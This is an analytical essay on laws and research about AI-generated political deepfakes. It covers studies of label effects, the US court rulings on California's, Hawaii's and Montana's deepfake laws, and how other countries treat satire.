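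Evidence on persuasion suggests that labels do little to weaken a message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans written arguments about public policies and told some of them that AI had written the text. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average with or without one, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*. Labels probably matter more for images than for text, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, while a video is poor evidence of an event that never took place. But a deepfake often makes an argument too, and viewers who learn that the hospital announcement is synthetic may still conclude that the candidate neglects hospitals.

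These experiments measured beliefs, attitudes and intentions, not votes. An effect of a quarter of a standard deviation on belief in one image would be very hard to detect in an election result.

### Unlabelled fakes gain a little credibility

People used to seeing labels on synthetic media may take a missing label as a sign that a clip is genuine. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw twelve posts, mostly political, six with real photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. In the two groups that saw labels, three of the six AI images carried one, reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

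Both labels reduced the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations, while unlabelled images gained about 0.05. The *Unintended Consequences* experiments also found that people who saw some labelled posts rated unlabelled content as more authentic.

A gain of 0.05 is tiny, but it applies to every image without a label. If a share *s* of fakes carries a label, the average change in how authentic fakes seem is −0.27*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*). Labels lower this average only if *s* is more than about one in six, because below that the extra trust in unlabelled fakes outweighs the doubt about labelled ones. The true threshold is probably lower, since the researchers labelled half of the fakes and the spillover would probably shrink if people saw fewer labels. Real photographs also gain credibility, which is a benefit.

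It matters more which fakes carry the labels. About 78% of the deepfakes in Walker and colleagues' sample from the 2024 US election did not rely on deception. If their makers labelled them all and the makers of the deceptive 22% labelled none, most fakes would have labels and the average would look good. But the labels would mainly reduce belief in fakes that few people took for real, such as superheroes and grim reapers, and would slightly increase belief in the unlabelled fakes that could mislead people. The participants in the German experiment were also young (31 on average) and well educated, so the size of the effect among older voters is unknown.

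### Labels on attack ads

A label on a fake attack ad may protect the target by raising doubt about the attack, but a 2024 study found that it also hurts the candidate who ran the ad. Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University and three co-authors showed political ads by fictional candidates to more than 1,000 people, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Participants rated candidates as less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads carried an AI disclaimer. On attack ads, the disclaimer did more harm to the candidate who ran the ad than to the one under attack, whom viewers rated as more trustworthy.

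That penalty is a useful deterrent against openly sponsored attacks, but it also gives sponsors a strong reason to hide their identity. Because the candidates were fictional, participants had no loyalty to either side. In a real contest, committed supporters might forgive their own candidate, so the penalty could be smaller.

The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation has since reported a similar effect on ads with no AI in them. Its researchers added disclaimers to videos, and viewers became more mistrustful of the message whether the video was real or synthetic, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The association's members have an interest in this result because they make political ads and would have to carry the disclaimers, but it agrees with what Altay and Gilardi found for headlines. Campaigns therefore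 have a reason not to add precautionary labels to minor or doubtful uses of AI. However, participants from both parties in the New York University study preferred a disclaimer whenever an ad used AI, even harmlessly.

### How labels get lost

Elon Musk shared Christopher Kohls's video of Kamala Harris without its parody label. The label warned viewers not to take the video literally, though it would not by itself have met a typical labelling rule because it did not say that AI had made the video. A label in a caption is lost when someone downloads the clip and uploads it again, which is why the EU code asks signatories to embed the label in the content. Users can still crop or cover an embedded label, or cut the first seconds of a video that carries its notice only at the start.

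Machine-readable marks can get lost too. A screenshot doesn't copy a picture's metadata. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the picture itself and can survive copying, but a determined person can degrade it, as Roth and Gotsis note. The AI Act binds suppliers of finished AI systems, including open-source ones, but not suppliers of free, open-source models that are only components. Someone with technical skill who wants to deceive can therefore avoid the mark altogether by downloading such a model and building a tool that doesn't add one.

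Signatories to the EU code promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). If someone removes a robust mark anyway and the fake spreads, it is unclear who is liable, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. The tool's supplier met its duty, and the person who removed the mark may be an exempt private individual. Platforms are in the best position to restore a lost label because they can compare a new upload with a labelled original, but Article 50 does not require them to do so.

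### Labels compared with removal

A label that is in the clip from the start reaches even the first viewers, while a takedown affects only later ones. Suppose that 100,000 people would see a fake and that 30% would believe it without a label. A label that lowers belief by a quarter of a standard deviation would cut the number of believers from 30,000 to about 22,000, or about 8,000 fewer. If the post's remaining views halve every 80 minutes, a takedown three hours after posting would prevent 21,000 views and so about 6,300 believers. The label prevents slightly more, without deleting anything. For a video that draws viewers for days, however, a takedown after three hours would prevent nearly all of the 30,000. The comparison also assumes that the maker adds the label. If an authority has to order it after three hours, it reaches only the last 21,000 viewers and prevents about 1,700 people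 from believing the fake.

A label rule can be simple to apply. In Brazil, an official needs to establish only whether AI made the clip and whether it carries the notice, however harmful or realistic the scene is. Under the US and EU rules, the official must also judge whether the content could deceive, which is harder. Wrongly requiring a label harms the speaker less than wrongly removing a post, since the post stays up. But a label on a genuine recording makes people doubt something true, which might help a candidate who was recorded doing something damaging. An authority in doubt could still order a label first and consider deletion later. The TSE did something close to this in the football case, when it allowed Lindbergh Farias to repost his video with a notice.

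A label rule lets satirists keep their audience but forces them to add words to the joke that they would not have chosen. US courts have objected to compulsory labels on parody for that reason. The EU's rule is lighter, but the Commission requires the satire to be evident, so satirists cannot use it when the joke depends on the audience being briefly unsure whether the content is real.

Partisans can also use label rules against each other. A missing notice is easier to prove than an intent to deceive, and words such as "prominent" and "sufficient" leave room for complaints that a label was too small or too brief. Campaigns without lawyers will find those complaints harder to answer. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that challengers' campaigns used more detectable AI than incumbents', whose scores were about 20% lower, so challengers are more likely to face both the complaints and the loss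 of trust that comes with a label.

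## Satire and constitutional limits

California's AB 2839 allowed AI-made satire of politicians around an election only if the satirist added a notice in letters at least as large as any other text on the screen. Christopher Kohls complained that the notice would cover his whole video. Federal judge John Mendez suspended most of the law in October 2024 and ruled against all of it in August 2025. In January 2026, a judge in Hawaii struck down a similar law for much the same reasons. Australia's constitution protects political speech less strongly, and New South Wales has passed a ban that US courts would probably reject.

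### The Harris video and AB 2839

Kohls posted his video on 26 July 2024 with the word "PARODY" in its title. It paired a Kamala Harris campaign ad with a clone of her voice that called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk's repost drew more than 100 million views, according to the complaint summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). Two days later Governor Gavin Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. He signed AB 2839 on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day.

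The law applied to anyone who knowingly and with malice distributed an election communication containing "materially deceptive" content, meaning digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. It prohibited fakes of candidates that were reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects, and fakes of officials or voting machines that were reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such content could seek damages, even from someone who had only reposted it.

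Satirists could avoid liability by displaying the notice "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" for the entire length of the video, in text at least as large as any other in the video. The notice is 64 characters long. If the largest text in a widescreen video is a 16-character title that fills the width of the frame, the notice needs four lines at that size. If each line is twice as tall as a letter is wide, the four lines take up 89% of the screen's height. With a title half as large, the notice would need two lines and take up 22%. A satirist could therefore shrink the notice by shrinking all the other text, but Kohls was imitating a campaign ad, and those tend to use large text.

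Mendez's October 2024 order left in force only the law's rule on spoken notices in audio recordings. He thought then that a labelling requirement could be constitutional if it was narrow enough. California did not appeal.

### The August 2025 judgment

The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer and blogger, later joined the case. Mendez ruled for all three plaintiffs on 29 August 2025 in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

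He first found that AB 2839 discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. It covered only certain subjects, such as candidates and ballots, and only false depictions of them. It penalized fakes that damaged a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. It also treated speakers differently. Broadcasters and websites, for instance, were exempt from damages, but someone like Kohls was not. Together these distinctions triggered strict scrutiny, under which a law that restricts speech by its content must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Both sides accepted that this test applied.

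California argued that the law fell within the few kinds of false speech that the First Amendment does not protect, such as defamation and fraud. Mendez found that it went further than either. Defamation concerns actual damage to a reputation, whereas AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm and also covered harm to a candidate's chances of winning. Fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and was harmed by it. An intent to manipulate voters was not enough to remove constitutional protection, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), about a man who lied about winning a medal, that the Constitution protects even some deliberate lies. Mendez gave most weight to who could sue. Only the person defamed can bring a defamation claim, but almost any viewer could sue under AB 2839, and he feared that malicious lawsuits would deter lawful speech.

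He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. The state had pointed to the fake calls in Joe Biden's voice that urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. Its expert also gave evidence that deepfakes can confuse voters and discourage them from voting.

The law failed the second half of the test because the state had not shown that milder measures would not be enough. People harmed by a deepfake can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. California could have limited the ban to lies about when, where and how to vote, or to falsehoods that actually intimidate or obstruct voters. It could have allowed only harmed candidates to sue. It could also have paid for public education about AI, or relied on fact-checkers and Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections.

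Most of these alternatives would do little for the mayoral candidate in the hospital clip, because the clip does not concern voting times and a defamation case would outlast the campaign. A correction would help more, but like a takedown, it often comes after most people have seen the post. California's expert argued that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections, and the plaintiffs' expert replied that Community Notes already work at scale. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs, largely because the state had to prove its case and had not tried the alternatives. Unlike a late takedown, a late correction does not remove anyone's lawful post.

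### Why the satire exemption did not save the law

California argued that AB 2839 did not cover Kohls's work because parody is not presented as an authentic record. But the state had earlier told the court that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real, and Mendez relied on that statement. Parody imitates its target, so a good AI parody of a politician's voice will often sound authentic, and the law did not require that the parody fool anyone.

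Kohls therefore needed the exemption, which required the notice. The state compared the notice to the disclosures campaigns make about who paid for an ad, which face a more lenient test. Mendez replied that satire is creative work and that a compulsory notice changes what the satirist says and "would kill the joke".

The state then suggested deleting only the rule on font size. Mendez refused because, without the main ban, the remaining notice requirement would bind people who make jokes but not people who make serious fakes. He also withdrew his earlier exception for spoken notices. His reasoning leaves some room for a rule that requires labels on all deceptive material, but such a rule would still face strict scrutiny, as does any law compelling non-commercial speech in the Ninth Circuit.

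Finally, the judge found the law too vague to obey. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and anger everyone else, so whether it harms her electoral prospects depends on who watches it. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris video was unlawful. This weakened the state's position because Newsom had publicly used that video to justify the legislation.

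Mendez concluded that AB 2839 was unconstitutional in all its applications, but his order protects only the three plaintiffs from enforcement by California's attorney general and secretary of state. The ruling does not bind other trial judges, so another satirist could cite it but would have to win the argument again.

### The case for the law, and the appeal

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research group, supported California although it is generally wary of limits on online speech. In its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, EPIC objected to ruling on the whole law at once. A plaintiff who brings such a facial challenge must show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Nobody had enforced AB 2839, so both sides were guessing how it would be used. The legislature had passed it by votes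 of 32 to 6 and 63 to 8.

EPIC argued that many of those uses of the law were similar to ones courts already accept under other laws. It compared faking an election official to impersonating a government officer, which is a crime, and faking a candidate to exploiting someone's likeness without permission. If parts of the law were invalid, EPIC wanted the court to remove only those. It also thought counter-speech was a poor remedy when people cannot tell the lie from the truth, when the lie spreads faster, or when recommendation algorithms keep corrections from the people who saw the lie.

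Mendez answered that a law that discriminates by viewpoint is invalid even if it has valid uses, and he noted that EPIC itself had conceded that AB 2839 was broader than the laws it resembled. Still, the two positions are fairly close on fakes about voting, since EPIC would have kept the part of the law that covered impersonated election officials and Mendez suggested that the legislature could write a narrow ban on lies about voting. Protect Democracy (2024), a nonprofit that supported neither side, also argued that the Constitution does not protect many political deepfakes.

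California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 19 September 2025 (No. 25-6138). Both sides' arguments concern AB 2655, the companion law that required platforms to remove or label deepfakes, so the judgment on AB 2839 appears to stand unchallenged. The state filed its opening brief in January 2026, and its opponents answered in March. *Kohls v. Bonta*, the case page kept by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, lists no ruling.

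The appeal could still affect satire. Mendez struck down AB 2655 on the ground that federal law shields platforms, without ruling on free speech. Alliance Defending Freedom, in its *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), asks the Ninth Circuit to find that the law also violates the First Amendment. AB 2655 and AB 2839 define deceptive content in nearly identical words, according to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), so a First Amendment ruling would probably decide AB 2839's future too. But if the judges agree with Mendez about the federal shield, they need not discuss satire.

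### Hawaii's Act 191

Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024 avoided the one-sidedness of California's law. It prohibited people from distributing deceptive, digitally made media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. It therefore covered both flattering and hostile fakes, as well as fakes about ballot questions. It applied from the first working day of February in each election year until the general election, about nine months in 2026.

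Anyone could avoid the ban by adding a notice, whether or not the material was satire. A video had to show the notice throughout, in letters as large as its largest text, and edited media also had to cite the original recordings. A first offence was a petty misdemeanor. The person depicted could sue, and so could candidates the material was likely to harm and organisations representing voters it was likely to deceive.

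The Babylon Bee challenged Hawaii's law with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers. O'Brien wanted to post AI-made pictures of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels". Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for them on 30 January 2026, three days before the ban was due to resume (*Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

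Hawaii argued that the plaintiffs had no reason to fear prosecution because no reasonable person believes satire. Judge Park pointed out that readers had mistaken Babylon Bee articles for news and that fact-checkers had examined them. The state had also never promised not to prosecute. By contrast, Kohls lacked standing to challenge Minnesota's ban because the court found that no reasonable person would believe videos labelled as parody.

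Park did not think the law discriminated by viewpoint on its face, but she expected it to do so in practice, because candidates do not sue over fakes that help them. She still applied strict scrutiny, because the law singled out political subjects, favoured broadcasters and other service providers, and compelled satirists to add a notice. The law failed because Hawaii had not shown that less restrictive measures would be inadequate. Banning flattering fakes as well would therefore not be enough to save such a law in her court.

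Her list of alternatives overlapped with Mendez's. Hawaii could correct false claims itself, set up a database or committee to flag them, or teach people to recognise deepfakes. It could also limit lawsuits to candidates who had suffered actual harm, or use its existing laws, including one that forbids knowingly publishing false information about voting times or a candidate's withdrawal. That law would probably cover a fake like the one in Buenos Aires, where Mauricio Macri appeared to announce that his party's candidate had pulled out, but it would not cover the hospital clip.

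Park's ruling is least convincing on education. The experts agreed that education helps people recognise deepfakes, and the state's expert added that it costs more than a ban. She answered, correctly under Supreme Court precedent, that a state can't restrict speech to save money. But evidence that education helps doesn't show that it would work as well as a ban in the last week of a campaign. The lack of such evidence counted against Hawaii because the state had to prove that the alternatives would fail, and there was no sign that its legislature had considered any.

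The law's breadth was easier to criticise, because it covered media made with any "digital technology" without defining the term, and the state's lawyer conceded that it could apply to a private message seen by one person. Park also found that a speaker could not know in advance what counted as a reckless risk of changing votes.

### Australia's test and the New South Wales ban

Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment, but its High Court has inferred a freedom of political communication from the constitutional requirement that the people choose their members of parliament. This implied freedom limits the laws parliaments can pass but gives individuals no personal right to speak.

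In *McCloy v New South Wales* (2015), the High Court of Australia set out how to test a law against the Constitution's implied freedom of political communication. A court first asks whether the law burdens political communication and whether its purpose is legitimate and compatible with representative government. If the answer to both is yes, the court asks whether the law is suitable, meaning it has a rational connection to its purpose; necessary, meaning no obvious and compelling alternative would be equally practicable and less restrictive; and adequate in its balance, meaning its benefit justifies the burden on speech. The High Court used this test to uphold the state's limits on political donations.

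Australian judges weigh a law's purpose and its burden on speech. This differs from American strict scrutiny mostly because they do not start by presuming that a law restricting speech based on its subject is invalid. South Australia's Supreme Court upheld a law against misleading election advertising in *Cameron v Becker* (1995), even though the law required courts to rule on the truth of political claims.

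New South Wales has gone further than California did, because under its main offence a label does not make a fake of a real person lawful. Parliament exempted cartoons and animated drawings but declined to include defences of substantial truth or fair comment, both of which defamation law usually offers. A defence of substantial truth could have protected a campaigner who used AI to re-enact what a candidate really said at an unrecorded meeting. Fair comment could have protected a satirist whose invented scene expressed an honest opinion about real events.

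There is a reasonable case for leaving out the defences of truth and honest opinion. With them, a magistrate would have to decide during a campaign whether a political claim was true or an opinion honestly held. Without them, the court need only decide whether AI made the scene and whether the scene happened. But satire's legality then depends on how it looks. The offence allows a cartoon of the premier taking a bribe but may prohibit a photorealistic picture of the premier as a superhero, even though nobody would believe it.

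A court's decision on the ban would depend mainly on whether it is necessary. A challenger could point to two alternatives that Australian legislators have already drafted. The state's own rule for invented people and places allows synthetic depictions that carry a notice saying they were digitally generated. The lapsed federal bill excluded mainly satirical communication. The state could reply that labels reduce belief in a fake only moderately and that the ban applies only during the campaign. This is a serious argument for banning deceptive fakes but a weak one for banning obvious jokes, which deceive almost no one even without a label.

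### Satire in South Korea, Singapore and Brazil

South Korea's ban contains no exemption for satire. A caricature can fall outside the ban if it is easy to tell from reality, but the election commission's complaint about the prison-uniform images suggests that it interprets this condition narrowly.

Singapore's ban has no exemption for satire, and labelling a parody does not make it legal. The ban covers a depiction only if some members of the public could reasonably believe it, so parody is allowed when nobody could. The government ordered no AI parody removed in the 2025 election. Officials usually act on a candidate's declaration, so a parody will usually stay up if the candidate it depicts does not make one.

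Brazil's judges protect satire more than the text of its deepfake rules does. In 2018, the Supreme Federal Court struck down an older rule that had barred broadcasters from ridiculing candidates before elections. But the electoral court still acted against Lindbergh Farias's football video and Evandro Leitão's joke endorsements. The electoral court's September 2026 realism test gives such jokes a better chance of being allowed, though they still need labels and must stay offline during the blackout.

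The table applies these rules to a video like Kohls's that appears during the restricted period. The video uses a convincing clone of a candidate's voice to make her say absurd things, and its title includes the word "parody".

| Place | Exemption for satire | Likely result for the clip |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 (blocked) | Yes, with a prescribed notice | Unlawful, because a title is not the notice |
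| Hawaii, Act 191 (struck down) | None, but a prescribed notice exempted any media | Unlawful without the notice |
| Minnesota | None | Lawful, because a reasonable person would not believe it |
| New South Wales | Cartoons and animated drawings only | Unlawful without the candidate's written consent |
| Australia, federal bill (lapsed) | Yes, if satire was the dominant purpose | Probably lawful |
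| South Korea | None | Unlawful if it serves campaigning and is hard to tell from reality |
| Singapore | None | Removable if some of the public would believe it and the candidate objects |
| Brazil | None | Unlawful if it could pass for a genuine recording; otherwise needs an AI notice |

### Deciding what counts as satire

A satire exemption requires somebody to decide whether a clip is satire, and the man who posted the hospital clip would certainly claim to be joking once he faced a fine. AB 2839 exempted satire that carried a notice, but this did not avoid the problem. Either a judge still had to decide whether a clip with the notice was satire, or every clip with the notice qualified and the exemption was a labelling rule for everyone.

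Legislators can choose what the official should look at, but each choice has a drawback. Under Australia's lapsed federal bill, the official would have had to decide the communication's dominant purpose. Kohls's video was meant both to amuse people and to hurt Harris's candidacy, and no document would settle which purpose was dominant. Minnesota's test depends on what a reasonable person would believe, which changed for the same video when Musk shared it without its label. The New South Wales exemption depends on form, which is easiest for an official to check, but it does not protect satirists who imitate real footage.

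Short deadlines make these judgments worse. AB 2655 would have given platforms only 36 hours to answer a user's report. X Corp. illustrated the difficulty with a 2023 Republican video, an openly AI-generated vision of a second Biden term with international crises and rising crime. California's legislators had cited the video as an example of AI misinformation. X could not tell whether the law would treat it as satire, a false depiction of Biden or ordinary harsh campaigning.

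### How much speech the bans deter

American judges do not need a measurement of the chilling effect to act on it. O'Brien swore that she would hold back specific posts rather than add a notice or risk a penalty. Judge Park accepted this as an injury, following precedents that let people challenge a law without first breaking it. This is a sensible rule for access to a court, because otherwise only people willing to risk prosecution could sue.

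O'Brien's sworn statement is weak evidence of how much speech the law deterred. She was one person, and under this rule a plaintiff has to swear to something similar to stay in court. The Babylon Bee declared that it would keep making satire about Hawaii's politicians. Kohls told Judge Mendez that he had posted a new video mocking an elected official before the judge suspended AB 2839. In the Minnesota case, Kohls also argued that the law would stop others from sharing his work, but the appeals court found no evidence of this. However, people who sue are probably bolder than most, so the speakers a ban silences may never appear in a case.

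The claim that platforms would delete too much is also a prediction. X Corp. argued that AB 2655 punished platforms for leaving up unlawful posts but not for removing lawful ones, and Mendez agreed that this would encourage excessive removal. The incentive was real, but platforms never had to respond to it because the court barred enforcement against X and Rumble, and California agreed not to enforce the law against other platforms.

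Neither Mendez's judgment nor Park's cites a survey of satirists or a count of posts that people withheld. The closest measurement comes from Gueorguieva and colleagues, who found no clear fall in candidates' use of AI after their states passed labelling laws. Candidates have lawyers and many uses for AI besides satire, so a comedian with a few thousand followers might react differently. South Korea's 21,000 takedown requests cover only material that officials acted against, so they don't measure how much people refrained from making.

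Researchers could test whether South Korea's 90-day ban deters satire by counting AI-made political satire on South Korean sites in the month before the ban begins and the month after, saving each post as it appears so that later deletions do not distort the count. Interest in an election normally grows as the vote approaches, so a fall in satire while other political posts increased would suggest that the ban had deterred people from posting it. The same comparison in a neighbouring country without a ban would help to rule out other causes.

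The evidence for some of the harm that the bans are supposed to prevent is equally uncertain. Park noted that no research in the record supported the Hawaii legislature's claim linking deepfakes to election violence, and that nothing showed whether the legislature had considered an actual case of a deepfake affecting an election. The experts' studies concerned confusion and trust among viewers, which may influence whether and how people vote. Under strict scrutiny, the state has to prove that its law is necessary, so this uncertainty favours the speaker. South Korean officials can act on any possibility that a video will mislead, so there the same uncertainty works against the person who made it.

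## Partisan use of complaints and enforcement powers

A ban on synthetic media can serve one political side in two ways. Rivals can file complaints that take up an opponent's time and money and damage their reputation, even if the complaints fail. Officials can also pursue one party's fakes and overlook another's. These risks need different safeguards, because letting officials dismiss weak complaints early does not stop an official from favouring one side.

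### Pride flags and a gas pump in Montana

A dispute among Montana Republicans shows how complaints by rivals work. Before the 2 June 2026 primaries, a political committee called Accountability in State Government sent hundreds of mailers attacking Republican candidates. Its treasurer, Dan Bartel, was a former Republican state senator.

Two of the mailers used real photographs of Jennifer Carlson, a former legislator running for the state House, and Eric Albus, a representative running for the state Senate. Drew reports in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* that the committee had digitally added pride flags and pronoun buttons. A third mailer showed Representative Llew Jones with a gas pump that charged an "arm" and a "leg". Carlson and Albus complained to the Commissioner of Political Practices, who enforces Montana's campaign laws. The commissioner also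 received a complaint about the Jones mailer.

The wording of the flag mailers was arguably more misleading than the pictures. The mailers accused both candidates of having "joined every Democrat" in voting for arts grants to groups that pushed "woke nonsense". But nearly every Republican in the Republican-controlled House also voted for the grants bill, which passed 95 to 5 in 2023, and Bartel voted for it in the Senate. Montana's deepfake law does not cover a misleading sentence that a person wrote, so the candidates could use it only against the flags and buttons.

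Carlson told Drew that the mailer was false, that its sender had broken the law, and that legislators should obey the laws they pass. Nothing suggests that she doubted her complaint, but a target has to answer a sincere complaint too, and doing so is as much of a burden as answering a cynical one.

### How three mailers could lead to a felony charge

The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025), known as Senate Bill 25, applies to people and groups "working in an official election capacity", a phrase it does not define. Within 60 days of the start of voting, they may not pay for or sponsor a deepfake of a candidate or party on the ballot if they knew or should have known that it was one. News reports usually count the 60 days back from the election itself, which would make the period start later.

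A deepfake must show someone doing something that did not happen, or give a fundamentally different impression from the original recording. Its maker must also intend to injure a candidate's or party's reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. Putting a flag in Albus's hand fits the first requirement fairly well. But the law exempts satire and parody, which it doesn't define, and any communication that carries a prescribed notice.

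Anyone who breaks the law faces penalties that rise with each "sufficiency finding", the commissioner's decision that the evidence supports a complaint.

| Finding against the same speaker | Consequence |
|---|---|
| First | Civil penalties |
| Second | Referral for a misdemeanor prosecution: up to US$500, six months in jail, or both |
| Third | Referral for a felony prosecution: up to US$5,000, two years in prison, or both |

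The act does not require the findings to come from separate elections, and it does not require a conviction before the next step. Read literally, it could therefore let three successful complaints about three mailers from a single primary lead to a felony referral. A complainant can gain a lot by splitting one grievance into several complaints.

### Sixteen weeks of waiting

Most of the dates come from the *Declaration of Commissioner Christopher J. Gallus* (2026), the sworn statement of the official who handled the complaints. The lawsuit dates come from AI Challenge Watch's page tracking the case, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

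| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 April and 4 May | The commissioner receives the three complaints |
| 6 May | Bartel and the committee sue in federal court |
| 8 May | The commissioner extends the deadline for an answer to 18 May, at the request of Bartel's lawyer |
| 2 June | Primary election |
| 17 July | Bartel asks the court to suspend enforcement |
| 30 July | The commissioner asks for an official answer by 10 August |
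| 10 August | Bartel's lawyer asks for dismissal or, failing that, a pause until the lawsuit ends |
| 20 August | The commissioner declares that the mailers are satire and that dismissal is appropriate |
| 21 August | Court hearing |
| 16 September | The judge bars enforcement against Bartel and the committee |

The first complaint had been open for 114 days when the commissioner announced his conclusion. Part of the delay came from Bartel's lawyer, who asked for the first ten-day extension and later offered a pause as an alternative to dismissal. But the commissioner also allowed more time after 18 May because the law was new and the lawsuit was pending, and he did not request an official answer until 30 July.

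When he did decide, he needed no further facts. He wrote that the oversized buttons and the money flowing from the gas nozzle were humorous or outlandish ways of criticising voting records, and so fell within dictionary definitions of satire. The mailers could have been compared with those definitions in April, before the primary.

Gallus explains why his office did not do so. It has five days to decide whether a complaint meets basic requirements, and in doubtful cases it accepts the complaint to avoid disadvantaging voters who have no lawyer. He can still dismiss it once the target has responded. This helps inexperienced complainants, but it also forces the target to respond even to a complaint that fails on its face.

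The complaints and letters are also public. On 1 May, the Montana Commissioner of Political Practices' *Docket of Formal Complaints* (2026) listed the outcome of Carlson's complaint as "pending", so a voter looking it up before the primary could have read the accusation but not the commissioner's view of it.

One of Bartel's lawyers drew a harsher conclusion from the timing, suggesting in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) that the state was trying to avoid a ruling it expected to lose. The timing fits that theory, but the commissioner had also received Bartel's answer only ten days earlier.

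### Disclosure or prohibition

Janet Ellis, the Democratic state senator who sponsored the law, defended it as milder than its critics claimed. She said it "just requires disclosure" and doesn't stop anyone from publishing (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, 2026). Carlson made the same point.

Montana's notice is less intrusive than those that California and Hawaii prescribed. In print it must be in bold 12-point type, and in a video it has to fill only 4% of the picture's height. The other two states required letters as large as the largest text on screen.

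The wording of the notice is harder to defend. The speaker must declare that AI has significantly edited the image and that the image shows speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". Bartel's lawyers, Monforton and Schulman (2026), give the example in *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* of an advertisement saying that a senator voted to raise the gas tax. Readers who saw the notice might conclude that the vote was invented, although only the picture was.

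The notice could also be untrue. The definition of synthetic media covers images made with "other digital technology", so someone who added a flag with ordinary photo-editing software would have to attribute the flag to AI. A notice reading "digitally altered image" would solve both problems, but it would still force speakers to add words they had not chosen.

Attorney General Austin Knudsen's lawyers defended the law with arguments that Monforton and Schulman quote and dispute. The lawyers said the exemption for satire clearly covered the mailers, so Bartel had no reason to fear the law. They said it would be clear in the vast majority of cases what counted as a deepfake, and compared the notice to rules that make advertisers name their sponsors. They cited the 2024 calls that faked Joe Biden's voice as an example of the danger.

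Bartel's side replied that the complainants plainly did not think the mailers were satire, and that three complaints were still open while the state's lawyers said they obviously were. This was a strong reply because the exemption protects a speaker only when an official applies it, and by mid-August the commissioner had yet to act on the conclusion the lawyers had reached. The two offices had also used different sources to define satire, the lawyers relying on copyright law and the commissioner on online dictionaries.

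On the fake Biden calls, the plaintiffs replied that New Hampshire had charged the alleged organiser under its voter suppression laws, and that Montana already had a law against interfering with someone's vote. This argument is weaker for the hospital clip, which would not interfere with anyone's right to vote.

Monforton and Schulman (2026) challenge the legislature's reasons for the act in their opening brief, *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. They report that Ellis told a committee she had not heard of deepfakes being used in Montana, and they quote a representative who wanted legislators to be able to defend their honour. The act's preamble does dwell on damage to officeholders' reputations, and its definition of "candidate" includes incumbents. But the act began as a request from a legislative committee and passed a Republican-controlled legislature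 with a Democratic sponsor, so it was not one party's attempt to target the other.

### The September ruling

Judge Susan Watters ruled for Bartel and the committee on 16 September 2026, 48 days before the general election. According to AI Challenge Watch's summary, she found that the plaintiffs had standing and that the commissioner's promise to dismiss the complaints did not end the case. Their fear of enforcement was legitimate because of the complaints and the commissioner's handling of them, according to Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. The promise covered only the three old mailers, as Bartel's lawyer had pointed out at the hearing, and Bartel planned to send more.

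Watters accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but she found that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored, so it would probably fail strict scrutiny. The plaintiffs had argued that it allowed flattering deepfakes and banned hostile ones. The state could have answered that the law's definition also covers fakes that "otherwise deceive a voter", which a flattering one may do, but according to Monforton and Schulman it did not dispute the plaintiffs' claim.

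Her preliminary order protects only the plaintiffs, because in 2025 the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that cover people outside a case. During the autumn campaign, Bartel's committee could therefore send out AI-made attacks without a notice, while a candidate's campaign that did the same in reply still risked a complaint unless its mailer was satire.

Others in Montana were already disputing what counted as a "deepfake". On 11 May the commissioner received a complaint from John Fitzpatrick, a state legislator, about a video that linked his remarks to Barack Obama's 2008 comment about people who cling to guns or religion. Fitzpatrick alleged that the makers had used AI to make his photograph less attractive. In the response to *Fitzpatrick v. Schreiber*, Schreiber (2026) denied using any AI and listed the source of each image and recording and every change made to it.

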